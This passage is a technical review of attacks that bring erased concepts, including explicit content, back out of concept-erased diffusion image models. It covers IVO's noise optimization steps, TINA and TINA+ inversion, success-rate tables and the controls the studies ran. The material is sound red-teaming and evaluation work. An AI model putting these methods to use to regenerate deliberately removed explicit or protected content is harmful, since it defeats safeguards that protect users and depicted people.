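Selection complicates the comparison, as it did with the noise-based probe. The summary describes a search over 24 guidance strengths. Picking the best of 24 independent ordinary images could give up to 66% for UCE and 59% for ESD-x, which is more than guidance achieved without extra noise. Runs that start from the same noise aren't independent, so selection probably explains less than that. Measuring how much less would require a control that generates 24 ordinary images.

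Another of Lu and colleagues' tests comes closer to changing only the start. The unerased model performs the first few of 50 denoising steps, then passes its unfinished array to the erased model, which does the rest. Classifiers recognized the concept at these rates:

| Model | After 5 unerased steps | After 10 unerased steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unerased throughout | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% |
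| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Task Vector | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% |

After five of the 50 steps, the array is still very noisy, but for UCE it was enough to bring the concept back more than 40% of the time. Running the erased sampler backwards from that array would give an initial noise that leads to much the same picture, to the extent that the inversion is accurate. So a number of suitable starting points probably exist for UCE and both versions of ESD. They might not be typical noise samples, and a gradient search that starts from a random draw might not find them.

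Other studies also supply an initial noise to an erased model, but they obtain it from an existing image. Rusanovsky and colleagues invert images of the erased concept, and *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that inverted noise reproduced erased concepts more than 90% of the time with white-box access and no text prompt.

DOODL, DNO and MIRA optimize noise through the sampler of unedited models, while the studies of erased models steer the sampling run, borrow its first steps or invert an image. None of them tunes a random $x_T$ by backpropagating a concept score through an erased model's full sampler, so that form of the attack remains largely untested.

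The compute that gradient optimization needs suggests where it would be worth testing. If sampling uses 50 denoising steps with guidance, and a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, each update with checkpointing takes the equivalent of 400 network evaluations: 100 to generate the image, 100 to recompute the activations and 200 for the backward pass. Fifty updates would take about 20,000. At the rates Komaei Koma and colleagues measured, random sampling produces a first parachute after an average of about 7,100 evaluations in UCE and about 25,000 in ESD. Gradient optimization would have to succeed in far fewer than 50 updates to beat random sampling on UCE. An auditor would learn more from testing it on a model like ACE, which produced no recognizable parachute in 500 attempts.

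## Optimizing noise to match the unerased model's predictions

A tester can optimize an erased model's noise by comparing its predictions with the unerased model's for the same prompt and adjusting the noise until the predictions agree. This requires no gradient from a classifier. In *The Illusion of Forgetting*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this idea in an attack called Initial Latent Variable Optimization (IVO).

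According to *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), several earlier prompt attacks search for wording that minimizes the gap between the erased and original models' predictions. IVO makes the same comparison but keeps the prompt fixed and changes the initial noise. It requires white-box access to the erased model and a second model for comparison, called the surrogate, which is normally the unerased model.

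### From a photograph to a starting noise

To bring back parachutes, IVO proceeds as follows:

1. Take a reference photograph of a parachute and a caption for it.
2. Run the unerased model's sampler backwards from the photograph to get a starting noise.
3. Compute both models' noise predictions at one fixed step number and measure how far apart they are.
4. Backpropagate that difference to the noise, adjust the noise, and repeat.
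5. Generate an image with the erased model's full sampler and check it with a detector.
6. Store each successful noise in a pool, as a starting point for later prompts.

The gradient in step 4 passes through single network evaluations rather than the whole sampler, so each update takes little compute and IVO avoids the memory problems of DOODL and DNO. The detector is applied only to finished images and supplies no gradient, so a yes-or-no output is enough. The search never optimizes the final image, which is a drawback because two models can make the same prediction at one step and still produce different images.

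### The two losses

With $\theta$ for the erased weights and $\theta^*$ for the unerased ones, the May version minimizes

$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x',c,t)\rVert^2+\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x,\varnothing,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(\hat x_T,\varnothing,t)\rVert^2.$$

The formula contains three noise arrays, which the paper calls latents:

- $\hat x_T$ is the noise recovered from the photograph. It stays fixed.
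- $x$ is the noise that the search adjusts. It starts out equal to $\hat x_T$.
- $x'$ is the noise that the unerased model receives along with the prompt. The paper gives it the general symbol for a starting noise, which could mean a fixed array or the one under adjustment.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead authors, removes the ambiguity by giving both models the current noise, so $x'=x$.

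The first term, the matching loss, pushes the erased model's prediction for "parachute" towards the unerased model's. The second, the anchor loss, compares predictions without a prompt, which depend on what the noise contains. For a text-side edit like UCE, the anchor loss starts close to zero and grows as $x$ moves away from $\hat x_T$, so it keeps the search near the photograph.

The follow-up changes the anchor loss as well, and compares the erased model's *prompted* prediction with the unerased model's unprompted one. Write $\tilde p$ for the erased model's prompted prediction, and $p_c$ and $p_\varnothing$ for the unerased model's predictions with and without the prompt. The two losses then combine:

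$$\lVert\tilde p-p_c\rVert^2+\lVert\tilde p-p_\varnothing\rVert^2=2\left\lVert\tilde p-\frac{p_c+p_\varnothing}{2}\right\rVert^2+\frac12\lVert p_c-p_\varnothing\rVert^2.$$

If the search treats $p_c$ and $p_\varnothing$ as fixed targets at each update, it pulls the erased model's prediction towards their midpoint. When both come from the same noise, that midpoint is the classifier-free guidance prediction with a scale of one half. ESD trains the model towards a negative scale, so the search looks for noise where the erased model's prediction moves at least partly back towards the parachute.

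### From a divergence over all steps to a single step

Li and colleagues derive their losses from a more ambitious goal. They start with the KL divergence between the images that the erased model produces from the chosen noise and the images that the unerased model produces for the same prompt. They also require the noise to lie on a "semantic manifold" of arrays that carry the concept. They then bound the divergence by a sum over all denoising steps:

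$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb E\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2+\text{const}.$$

Finally, they keep one middle step, because the weight $w_t$ is close to its peak there, and replace the manifold condition with the anchor loss.

The term treated as a constant depends on the chosen noise, because it has to include how likely the unerased model would be to start from that noise. Dropping it removes the only term that would have favoured typical noise.

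The claim about the weight also looks wrong. For the standard random sampler, $w_t=\beta_t/\big(2(1-\beta_t)(1-\alpha_t)\big)$, where $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise that training adds at step $t$. With Stable Diffusion's usual schedule of 1,000 noise levels, the weight is close to its lowest in the middle, at about 0.0033 at level 500, compared with 0.0066 at level 100 and 0.0061 at level 1,000.

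The most serious gap is in the network's input. In the sum, the network at step $t$ receives $x_t$, the partly denoised array the sampler has reached by then, but IVO gives it the starting noise and a middle step number. The network was trained with that step number only on blends that already contained a good deal of picture. Computing the real $x_t$ would require running the sampler and backpropagating through it, which IVO avoids.

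So the losses are better understood as a heuristic with some experimental support. Li and colleagues tried four positions along the sampling run. With no limit on updates, two positions, one on each side of the middle, tied for the highest success rate, and the later one reached it sooner. The January version didn't follow the derivation closely, since it used a cosine distance for the matching loss and absolute differences for the anchor loss.

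The original motivation was also empirical. Li and colleagues recorded the mean and variance of each model's noise predictions over a whole sampling run, and measured the gap between erased and unerased models with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard distance between distributions. FMN had an MMD of 0.07 and produced the concept in 74.0% of images, while STEREO had an MMD of 5.26 and produced it in 12.5%. The relationship is loose, however. On explicit content, one model with an MMD of 3.27 produced no explicit images, fewer than STEREO, even though its gap was smaller than STEREO's. Across the six models plotted for parachutes, the rank correlation between MMD and the share of images showing the concept is about −0.7. A correlation between models also can't establish that shrinking the gap at one step, for one noise sample, will bring the concept back.

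### Why start from a photograph?

According to a theorem by Li and colleagues, a random start needs at least on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ updates, where $d$ is the number of entries in the noise and $\varepsilon$ is the target precision. An inverted start needs at most on the order of $\log(\gamma^2 d/\varepsilon)$ updates, where $\gamma$ bounds the difference between the two models' predictions near the concept. The gap should therefore grow with $d$. For Stable Diffusion's 16,384 entries, $d/\log d$ is about 1,700, but the unknown constants could make the actual ratio very different.

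Starting from inverted noise reduced the average number of updates from 14.41 to 5.67, a factor of 2.5. For violent content, the average fell from 5.71 to 4.11, a factor of 1.4. If these averages leave out failed runs or cut them short, the true gap is wider, but nothing in the data suggests a factor in the hundreds. An inverted start clearly helps, but all of these runs used noise of the same dimension, so they can't show whether the benefit grows with dimension.

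The proof also has weaknesses. It assumes that some noises make the total loss exactly zero. The erased model would then have to match two target arrays of 16,384 numbers each, but the search can adjust only 16,384 numbers, so in general no such noise exists. The proof also relies on a random draw being far from any one solution chosen in advance, but the draw can still be close to the nearest of many solutions, as the earlier toy model showed.

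### Success rates

The May version reports these averages over the erasure methods that it tested:

| Concept | IVO | Best prompt attack |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit content | 79.6% | 59.8% |
| Parachute | 87.7% | 49.0% |
| Van Gogh's style | 91.8% | 17.3% |

The averages hide some hard cases. IVO succeeded in only 16% of attempts against SalUn on explicit content and 62% against STEREO on Van Gogh's style. Its advantage also nearly disappears for two other objects, garbage trucks and tench (a fish), for which the supplement compares it with UnlearnDiffAtk:

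| Erasure method | Garbage truck, IVO | Garbage truck, UnlearnDiffAtk | Tench, IVO | Tench, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ESD | 96% | 16% | 56% | 38% |
| SPM | 92% | 96% | 86% | 98% |
| RECE | 46% | 14% | – | – |
| SalUn | 44% | 74% | 2% | 2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 32% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| STEREO | – | – | 12% | 0% |
| Mean | 68.3% | 66.7% | 43.0% | 39.7% |

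SPM trains small adapters that suppress the concept. The two attacks find different weaknesses, so an auditor who ran only one would sometimes reach the wrong conclusion. IVO did far better than the prompt attack against ESD with garbage trucks erased, but against AdvUnlearn the prompt attack succeeded every time and IVO succeeded in less than a third of attempts.

The tench results also show how much a comparison depends on how researchers run the competing attack. In the January version, the prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk averaged 6.4% on tench across five erasure methods, and IVO averaged 48.0%. In the May version, the averages for the same five methods were 47.2% and 51.2%. IVO's lead shrank from about 42 points to 4, almost entirely because UnlearnDiffAtk did better.

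The baseline for explicit content looks sound by comparison. Li and colleagues report success rates for UnlearnDiffAtk of 58% against STEREO and 16% against AdvUnlearn, while *BARRIER* (2026), which proposes another erasure method, reports only 4.21% and 3.40%. The experiments differ, but these results don't suggest that UnlearnDiffAtk was put at a disadvantage in the comparison with IVO. The 17.3% for Van Gogh's style calls for more caution, because in the follow-up UnlearnDiffAtk averaged 58.11% against ESD and 89.47% against UCE over six concepts, one of which was Van Gogh's style.

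Images from IVO also matched the original prompts better. For garbage trucks, the average CLIP score was 24.83, compared with 18.72 for UnlearnDiffAtk. Some advantage is expected, because a prompt attack adds or replaces words and the generator then produces an image from the altered prompt.

### How many prompts, and how much uncertainty

The May version doesn't give the number of prompts behind the individual results in its main tables, but it is probably 50. Every success rate for garbage trucks and tench is a multiple of 2%, *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) uses 50 prompts in its attack tests on Van Gogh and tench, and some of the January ablations are labeled "50". According to the paper's checklist, all core results are averages over several random seeds. But averages of several runs would rarely all be exact multiples of 2%, so each figure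 more likely comes from a single pass over the prompts.

On that assumption, the 95% intervals are wide:

| Result | Success rate | 95% interval with 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn, explicit content | 16% | 8–29% |
| STEREO, Van Gogh's style | 62% | 48–74% |
| AdvUnlearn, main table | 70% | 56–81% |
| AdvUnlearn, two ablation tables | 100% | 93–100% |

The 50 attempts aren't independent, because the pool lets a noise that worked for one prompt become the starting point for another. This makes the real uncertainty larger.

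The two results for AdvUnlearn, 100% and 70%, are too far apart to be due to chance. Both 100% figures have the same FID (172.4) and CLIP score (25.3), so they almost certainly describe one run, which used 50 prompts from NSFW-High, a set Li and colleagues collected themselves. In another ablation, which used both losses and prompts that name the unwanted content, IVO succeeded in 98.0% of attempts on NSFW-High but only 60.0% on a second set, Nude-118. Easier prompts are therefore the most likely reason for the 100%, and the 70% is the better guide to AdvUnlearn's robustness.

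The success rate and the number of updates also depend on how the prompts are worded. On NSFW-High, prompts that named the content outright took an average of 3.5 updates. Prompts without unsafe words succeeded in 86.0% of attempts and took 14.2 updates, and adversarial prompts succeeded in 90.0% and took 10.4.

### What each part contributes

On Nude-118, the matching loss alone gave 52.0% success, the anchor loss alone 42.0%, and the two together 60.0%. With 50 prompts, or even 100, the difference between 52% and 60% could be due to chance. The follow-up has a larger ablation, with percentages consistent with 240 attempts, in which the starting noise clearly mattered more than either loss. Its full method reached 95.42%. Removing one loss lowered this to 92.92% and removing the other lowered it to 90.42%, while replacing the inverted starting noise with random noise lowered it to 60.83%.

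The first paper compared four kinds of starting noise:

| Starting noise | Explicit content | Updates | Violent content | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.0% | 14.41 | 46.7% | 5.71 |
| From harmless images | 62.0% | 11.58 | 51.1% | 6.38 |
| From explicit images | 84.0% | 5.67 | 55.6% | 6.23 |
| From violent images | 74.0% | 9.43 | 66.7% | 4.11 |

In both cases, the matching reference images worked best. Inverted noise from harmless images had no clear advantage over random noise, so the benefit comes from what the images show, not from inversion itself. For explicit content, the 16-point difference between 68% and 84% has a margin of error of about 16 points if each figure comes from 50 prompts. The larger ablation in the follow-up makes the effect much more credible.

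The 68% from a random start is the better measure of what matching can do by itself, because a random start contains no photograph. Even that figure may include some luck, because if the tester generates an image after every update, as the follow-up did, a run of 14 updates gives the erased model about 15 chances to produce the concept.

An unexpected clue comes from tests in which an erased model took the place of the unerased surrogate. The columns show the model under attack:

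| Surrogate | ESD | UCE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased model | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ESD | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| UCE | – | 98% | 92% |
| AdvUnlearn | – | 100% | 84% |
| STEREO | 44% | 56% | 34% |
| RECE | 38% | 54% | 18% |

Li and colleagues conclude that erased models still resemble the original closely enough to guide the search, and that more strongly erased models guide it less well. This fits most of the table, but not the three cases in which a model served as its own surrogate. In those cases, if both models receive the same noise, as the follow-up specifies, the two losses of the May version start at zero, so there is no gradient and the noise never changes. If $x'$ was some other fixed noise, the search could only match the model's own prediction for that noise, which contains nothing from the unerased model. Yet in these three cases the attack succeeded in 98% of attempts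 on ESD and UCE, and 84% on AdvUnlearn.

The simplest explanation is that the inverted noise already produced the concept before any optimization. Rusanovsky and colleagues had found that inversion alone could recover erased concepts. If that happened here, a poor surrogate such as RECE would make results worse by moving the noise away from a starting point that already worked. These tests used the easier prompts, so this explanation may not apply to the main results. Generating images from each inverted noise without optimizing it would show how much the optimization adds.

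Li and colleagues also compared IVO with textual inversion, which learns a new word vector and does not change the noise. Textual inversion succeeded in 16% of attempts on ESD and 8% on AdvUnlearn, against 98% and 100% for IVO. However, they used general-purpose code for textual inversion, and a version designed for attacks does far better. *BARRIER* reports 66.31% for a learned-word attack on AdvUnlearn. It is still plausible that IVO does better, since *TINA+* also found that image inversion outperformed a learned-word attack in all six of its comparisons. Neither IVO nor textual inversion worked on F-Lite, a model whose training data contained no explicit images, which suggests that IVO needs something already in the weights.

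### Thirty images for every prompt

In the follow-up paper, Li and colleagues tested IVO on a larger scale, with six concepts, nine erased models and 80 prompts per concept. For each prompt, they inverted five reference photographs and generated an image from each starting noise and after each of five updates to it, which gave 30 candidates. A prompt counted as a success if the detector found the concept in any of them.

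IVO had an average success rate of 70.42% over the nine models, which still beat the prompt attacks but was no longer the highest. RECALL, an attack that keeps the text and optimizes an image supplied alongside it, averaged 71.27%.

None of the five attacks in the comparison just redraws the noise, but ordinary sampling also has a good chance of producing the erased concept in 30 tries. The same paper reports how often each erased model produced each concept in a single ordinary image. The third column below gives the average of $1-(1-p)^{30}$ over the concepts, where $p is that rate for each concept. As in the earlier uses of this formula, the result is an upper limit.

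| Erased model | One ordinary image | Upper limit, best of 30 | RECALL | IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 31.3% | 98% | 90.8% | 86.5% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 79% | 85.6% | 94.2% |
| ConceptPrune | 11.8% | 67% | 73.5% | 69.0% |
| RECE | 8.0% | 60% | 66.5% | 61.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 6.5% | 70% | 62.1% | 57.5% |
| STEREO | 3.7% | 45% | 50.2% | 59.6% |
| CeFlune | 3.2% | 35% | 45.0% | 43.5% |

For UCE, RECE, AdvUnlearn and ConceptPrune (which removes the weights that respond most strongly to the concept), 30 fresh seeds might have done at least as well as IVO. The true figures for fresh seeds are probably well below the limit, since failures tend to concentrate in certain prompts. Still, the results for these four models don't show that IVO finds anything random sampling would miss.

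The evidence is better for ESD. After it erased garbage trucks from the model, none of 200 ordinary images showed one. IVO's average of 94.17% over six concepts requires a success rate of at least 65% on garbage trucks, and the May version reports 96% for the same combination. Even if 1.5% of ordinary images contained a garbage truck, which is about the highest rate consistent with finding none in 200, 30 random draws would produce at least one only 36% of the time. IVO did find noises here that random seeds rarely produce, although the inverted photographs may explain much of its success.

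Picking from 30 candidates also gives the detector more chances to be wrong. The rule was especially lenient for Van Gogh, whose style counted as present if he was among the classifier's ten most likely artists.

Li and colleagues recognize that an attack can fool its detector, so they also check CLIP scores. IVO scored highest of the five attacks on every erased model. But when several candidates passed the detector, they kept the one with the highest CLIP score, so IVO's scores are partly a result of that selection.

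The follow-up proposes CeFlune, the erasure method in the last row of the table. CeFlune finds the linear layers whose activity changes most in character when the prompt names the concept, and fine-tunes only those. IVO had its lowest success rate on CeFlune among the nine models, but it still succeeded in more than four attempts out of ten. The parachute version's average CLIP score on unrelated captions fell from 25.75 to 19.58, a much larger drop than for any of the other five CeFlune models.

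### Other architectures

Li and colleagues also tested IVO on models other than Stable Diffusion 1.4, protected by Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). SLD leaves the weights unchanged and steers each sampling step away from unsafe content. In the January version of the paper, IVO's success rates at SLD's medium setting were 86% for Stable Diffusion 2, 82% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 90% for FLUX.

For Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, Li and colleagues converted the optimized noise into a noisy-looking image and gave it to the target model with the prompt, rather than setting the initial noise directly. On Stable Diffusion 2, where they tried both methods, the conversion lowered the success rate from 86% to 56%, but it lets the attack be used on models that accept only images and text.

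SLD was also a weak defense. In the follow-up's tests on Stable Diffusion 3, SLD at its *strong* setting raised the share of images in which the detector found no explicit content from 52.5% to only 59.5%. About 40% of ordinary images were therefore still flagged as explicit, even though this setting was stricter than the one IVO faced. The high success rates suggest that the attack can carry over to newer architectures, but they are little evidence of how well it would work on a newer model with well-erased concepts.

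Li and colleagues acknowledge that IVO relies on a surrogate and reference images, and that its use in black-box settings is limited. Its reference requirement is less strict than that of the test by Rusanovsky and colleagues, which starts from the image to be reproduced. One IVO experiment used a single reference image throughout, and the outputs shared only some local features with it.

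## Does a successful noise prove that the concept was retained?

A successful noise doesn't prove that the erased model kept the concept, because the optimized noise can itself supply the picture. Several studies nevertheless conclude that a model kept a concept, such as a parachute, because a noise makes the model draw it.

The conclusion also depends on what "kept" means. For Rusanovsky and colleagues, a model remembers a concept if it can generate it with reasonable likelihood, whether it saw such images in training or generalizes to them. Under this definition, one likely noise that yields a good parachute is enough to show that the model remembers parachutes. Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that most erasure methods leave knowledge of the concept intact and only damage its connection to words, where knowledge means visual features such as contours, textures and layouts. They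 start from the observation that erased models still generate the concept fairly often from ordinary prompts. This shows that some of the knowledge survived, but not that all of it did.

In their proof sketch for the noise-based probe, Lu and colleagues assume that weak signals of the concept persist somewhere in the erased model, so the sketch can't count as evidence that the signals are there.

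A narrower question is easier to test: do the erased weights contain information about parachutes in particular, beyond what any good image model has? A successful noise supports that claim only if three other explanations fail:

- The noise carries the picture, and the network merely unpacks it.
- The unerased model supplied the knowledge while guiding the search.
- The optimizer fooled the detector, and the image shows no parachute.

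Inversion is most open to the first explanation, because it starts from a finished picture, and hardly open to the third, because no classifier steers it. The third is the main worry for gradient ascent on a parachute score, as the earlier cases of score gaming showed. The first two both apply to IVO, which uses a photograph and the unerased model.

### The untrained-network control

The conference version of *TINA+*, from March 2026, called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that visual knowledge persists. Its method, TINA, inverts a picture through the erased model with an empty prompt, then regenerates the picture from the recovered noise, again with an empty prompt. Ordinary DDIM inversion uses the network's prediction at the cleaner array $x_{t-1}$ to estimate the noisier array $x_t$, and without a prompt the errors build up. TINA uses the exact relation instead. With the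 coefficients $a_t$ and $b_t$ of the DDIM step,

$$x_t=\frac{x_{t-1}-b_t\,\hat\epsilon(x_t,t)}{a_t}.$$

Because $x_t$ appears on both sides, TINA adjusts it by gradient descent until the two sides agree, then moves on to the next step.

In August 2026, the same group published the extended version, *TINA+*, with a control that undercuts the earlier claim. They ran the inversions through a U-Net with random weights, which had never learned anything from a picture. The table gives the share of 50 target images per column that a classifier still recognized after reconstruction:

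| Method, on the untrained network | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift's face |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DDIM inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a new initialization | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

TINA recovered Van Gogh's style in 44% to 80% of cases on erased models, and in 60% of cases on a network with no knowledge of any painter. Classifier error doesn't explain the second result, because the reconstructions did resemble their targets. In this control, the information about the image came from the noise.

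A simplified case shows how that can happen. Suppose the untrained network always predicted zero noise. Each DDIM step would then only multiply the array by $a_t$, and inversion would divide by it, so the recovered "noise" would be $\sqrt{\alpha_T}\,x_0$. This is a faint copy of the compressed picture, with a length of less than 10 instead of 128. The sampler would enlarge it again and return the original. A real untrained network doesn't predict exactly zero, but *TINA+* reports that the array also shrinks during inversion, when it should grow towards the Gaussian length.

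### How the regularizer works

TINA+ adds a penalty for this shrinkage. In ordinary diffusion training, $x_t$ is a blend of the picture and Gaussian noise, so its expected squared length, which the paper calls its energy, is

$$m_t=\alpha_t\lVert x_0\rVert^2+(1-\alpha_t)\,d,$$

where $d=16{,}384$ is the number of entries. The variance of the squared length is

$$v_t=2(1-\alpha_t)^2d+4\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)\lVert x_0\rVert^2.$$

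TINA+ measures how many standard deviations the array is from the expected value, and penalizes it only when it falls too far below:

$$r_t=\frac{\lVert x_t\rVert^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}},\qquad \text{penalty}=\max(0,\,-r_t-\tau)^2.$$

This test is loose, with a tolerance $\tau$ of 10, because inversion follows its own path and needn't match the statistics of random blending exactly. At the last step of the inversion, an array can be as short as about 121 without penalty, well below the usual range of lengths, and there is no upper limit.

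The other change is to skip the first few steps of the inversion, where the array is still almost the clean picture. The expected variation in these steps is so small that tiny numerical errors look like huge deviations. TINA+ instead blends the picture with some fresh noise and starts the inversion from the blend. As the table shows, this initialization reduced the false reconstructions, but removing them required the penalty.

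The penalty stayed inactive on the unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4 because the inversion already followed a plausible path. It visibly changed the result on the untrained network, where DreamSim, a measure of perceptual distance trained on human similarity judgments, rose from 0.181 to 0.493 for the Van Gogh targets and from 0.140 to 0.625 for the Taylor Swift targets.

### What still succeeded

The erased models passed this stricter test easily. The table compares TINA+ with UnlearnDiffAtk, the prompt attack, first on average over eight erased models per concept and then on STEREO alone:

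| Concept | UnlearnDiffAtk, average | TINA+, average | UnlearnDiffAtk, STEREO | TINA+, STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit content | 57.5% | 91.7% | 25.4% | 97.5% |
| Van Gogh's style | 46.9% | 66.8% | 0% | 46% |
| Church | 49.8% | 89.5% | 10% | 78% |
| Garbage truck | 39.3% | 79.3% | 6% | 66% |
| Parachute | 56.8% | 88.5% | 6% | 80% |
| Tench | 32.3% | 75.0% | 2% | 66% |

TINA+ also recovered three celebrities' faces from STEREO models in 94%, 46% and 64% of cases, where all five prompt attacks failed every time. After ESD erased parachutes from PixArt, a generator built on a transformer instead of a U-Net, none of 50 ordinary images showed one, but TINA+ brought them back in 42 of 50 attempts. TINA+ has an advantage in the comparison with prompt attacks, since it starts from a picture of a parachute, while a prompt attack has to make the model produce one from words.

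The penalty removed every false success on the untrained network but barely changed success on the erased models. Average success on Van Gogh's style fell from 69.5% without the penalty to 66.8% with it, over the same eight erased models. On tench, average success was 72.0% both with and without the penalty, over the five models tested both ways. The erased models' reconstructions therefore didn't depend on the shrinking trick.

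There are two reasons for caution about the zeros. With 50 images, a true rate of up to about 7% could still produce a zero. The group also used the untrained network both to diagnose the problem and to check the fix, so the test wasn't independent of the design.

### A network that passes without the concept

An untrained network is also a weak comparison because it has learned nothing, while the question concerns a model that has learned about skies, cloth and ropes but not about parachutes. A small calculation shows that the energy penalty can't, in principle, be used to distinguish the two models.

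Imagine a network that has learned only one number, the average squared entry of a compressed picture, $s^2$. Its best noise prediction is the array itself times a factor that depends on the step:

$$\hat\epsilon(x_t,t)=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\alpha_ts^2+1-\alpha_t}\,x_t.$$

Each DDIM step again multiplies the array by a single number. With fine steps, inverting a picture gives

$$x_t=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_ts^2+1-\alpha_t}{s^2}}\;x_0.$$

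If the picture's average squared entry is $s^2$, then $\lVert x_0\rVert^2=ds^2$ and the squared length of $x_t$ is exactly $m_t$, so the energy score is zero at every step. The recovered noise is the picture rescaled to a length of about 128, and the sampler turns it back into the picture. The fresh noise that TINA+ blends in at the start would remain as grain, because this network can't remove noise from a picture.

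So a network with no knowledge of shapes can satisfy the penalty perfectly. A test of the noise's spatial pattern, like the power spectrum that Hwang and colleagues use, would easily detect this case. A model with good general knowledge of images could do the same by representing a parachute as a combination of features it learned from other things, which would be much harder to detect.

*TINA+* offers further evidence that the network contributes something of its own. It plots the recovered noises for four erased objects, then the activations that those noises produced deep inside the U-Net. The noises didn't separate by object, but the activations formed four clear clusters. However, each object's noises went through a different model, the one from which ESD had erased that object. Activations from four different networks might well form four clusters whatever the pictures showed. Even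 a single network should produce different activations for pictures of fish and pictures of churches, whether or not it has any special memory of either. Running all the noises through one model, along with noises for objects it had never learned, would make the plot more informative.

### What likelihood adds

An ideal sampler has a starting noise for every picture, so the existence of one proves little. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore asked how likely the recovered noises were. For each erased model, they inverted pictures of the erased concept and ordinary photographs from COCO, a standard collection, and compared the negative log-likelihoods with those of Gaussian draws. Their relative distance divides the erased concept's distance from the Gaussian draws by that of the COCO photographs. A high value would mean that erasure had pushed the concept into an unlikely region. The appendices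 of Rusanovsky and colleagues' preprint give these values:

| Concept | Unerased model | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 2.17 | 2.43 | 2.15 |
| Church | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Garbage truck | 1.98 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Van Gogh's style | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.33 |
| Tench | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Erasure changed the measure very little, often in the wrong direction, and hardly affected reconstruction quality. For parachutes, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (an indicator of pixel accuracy) was 32.47 decibels with both ESD and the unerased model, and a classifier recognized 98% of ESD's reconstructions and 96% of the unerased model's. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the models retained the erased concepts.

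The recovered noises were about as likely as noises recovered from ordinary photographs, but both differed in likelihood from random draws. The published distances match the paper's histograms only if they are squared distances. After taking square roots, the noises for ESD's parachutes were about 620 units of log-likelihood from the Gaussian draws, and those for the photographs were about 400, while random draws have a standard deviation of only about 91. The unerased model's figures were about 670 and 460, so inversion seems to produce somewhat atypical noise whether or not the concept has been erased.

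This rules out the possibility that erasure made the initial noises for pictures of the concept much less typical than those for other pictures. A tester who accepts the noises recovered for ordinary photographs therefore has no reason to reject those recovered for parachutes.

The test doesn't show why the noises are equally likely. The ratio differs far more between concepts than between erased and unerased models. In an unerased model, it is 2.17 for parachutes and 0.52 for tench, so it mainly reflects some property of the pictures. The kind of picture may matter too. The COCO images are photographs, while the erased-concept images followed a protocol that, according to *TINA+*, generates them with the original Stable Diffusion. Most importantly, a model that had never learned about parachutes might also score about 2. Without that model's score, a value near 2 can't show that an erased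 model retained the concept. Because likelihood depends only on the noise's length, the one-number network above would also pass the test.

### Many noises for one picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues also found at least ten distinct starting noises for each of five pictures per concept. For parachutes in the ESD model, the average cosine distance between the noises was 0.80, compared with about 1 for independent draws. A defender who blocked one known noise would therefore leave the others.

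But the procedure produces the variety before it uses the erased part of the model. It starts from the compressed array of an unrelated photograph and optimizes that array until the decoder, which erasure doesn't change, outputs the target picture. Different photographs lead to different arrays that decode to nearly the same image, and ordinary inversion then gives each array its own noise. The unerased model's noises had the same average cosine distance of 0.80, as one would expect if the variety came mostly from the decoder. Starting from random arrays also gave adequate reconstructions, though the noises were closer together.

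For one picture, the noises were all about the same distance from the noise that direct inversion found, with an average of 152.14 and a standard deviation of 2.72. Rusanovsky and colleagues describe them as lying on a sphere around it, and ask whether a defender would have to remap the whole sphere. But nearly equal distances don't by themselves indicate a special structure, because they are normal in 16,384 dimensions, where the distance between two independent draws has a standard deviation of only about 1.

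The most useful control in the paper is the church photograph with shuffled patches. Its poor reconstruction, at 15 decibels, shows that inversion can't reproduce every image equally well. Rusanovsky and colleagues add that when a reconstruction is poor, the likelihood describes the reconstruction and not the original picture. Whether the church counts as recovered depends almost entirely on the detector used. After the researchers put the reconstructed patches back in order, a church classifier's confidence was about 0.0001, down from 0.99, while CLIP similarity to "church" had dropped by only about 10%.

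### Controls for noise optimization

Each control below removes one possible outside source of the concept, or one way of miscounting a success. The studies have covered them unevenly:

| Control | What it excludes | Studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | A picture in the starting noise | Li and colleagues; Lu and colleagues |
| No reference image | A picture anywhere in the search | Lu and colleagues; apparently the follow-up to IVO |
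| No unerased surrogate | Guidance from the original model | *TINA+*; Rusanovsky and colleagues; Lu and colleagues |
| Untrained network | Reconstruction without any learning | *TINA+* |
| Model trained without the concept | Reconstruction from general visual knowledge | Li and colleagues, on explicit content |
| Second detector | Errors of one classifier | Lu and colleagues; Rusanovsky and colleagues; in part Li and colleagues |
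| Human judges | Errors that detectors share | Komaei Koma and colleagues, for random seeds; Liu and colleagues, for unedited models |

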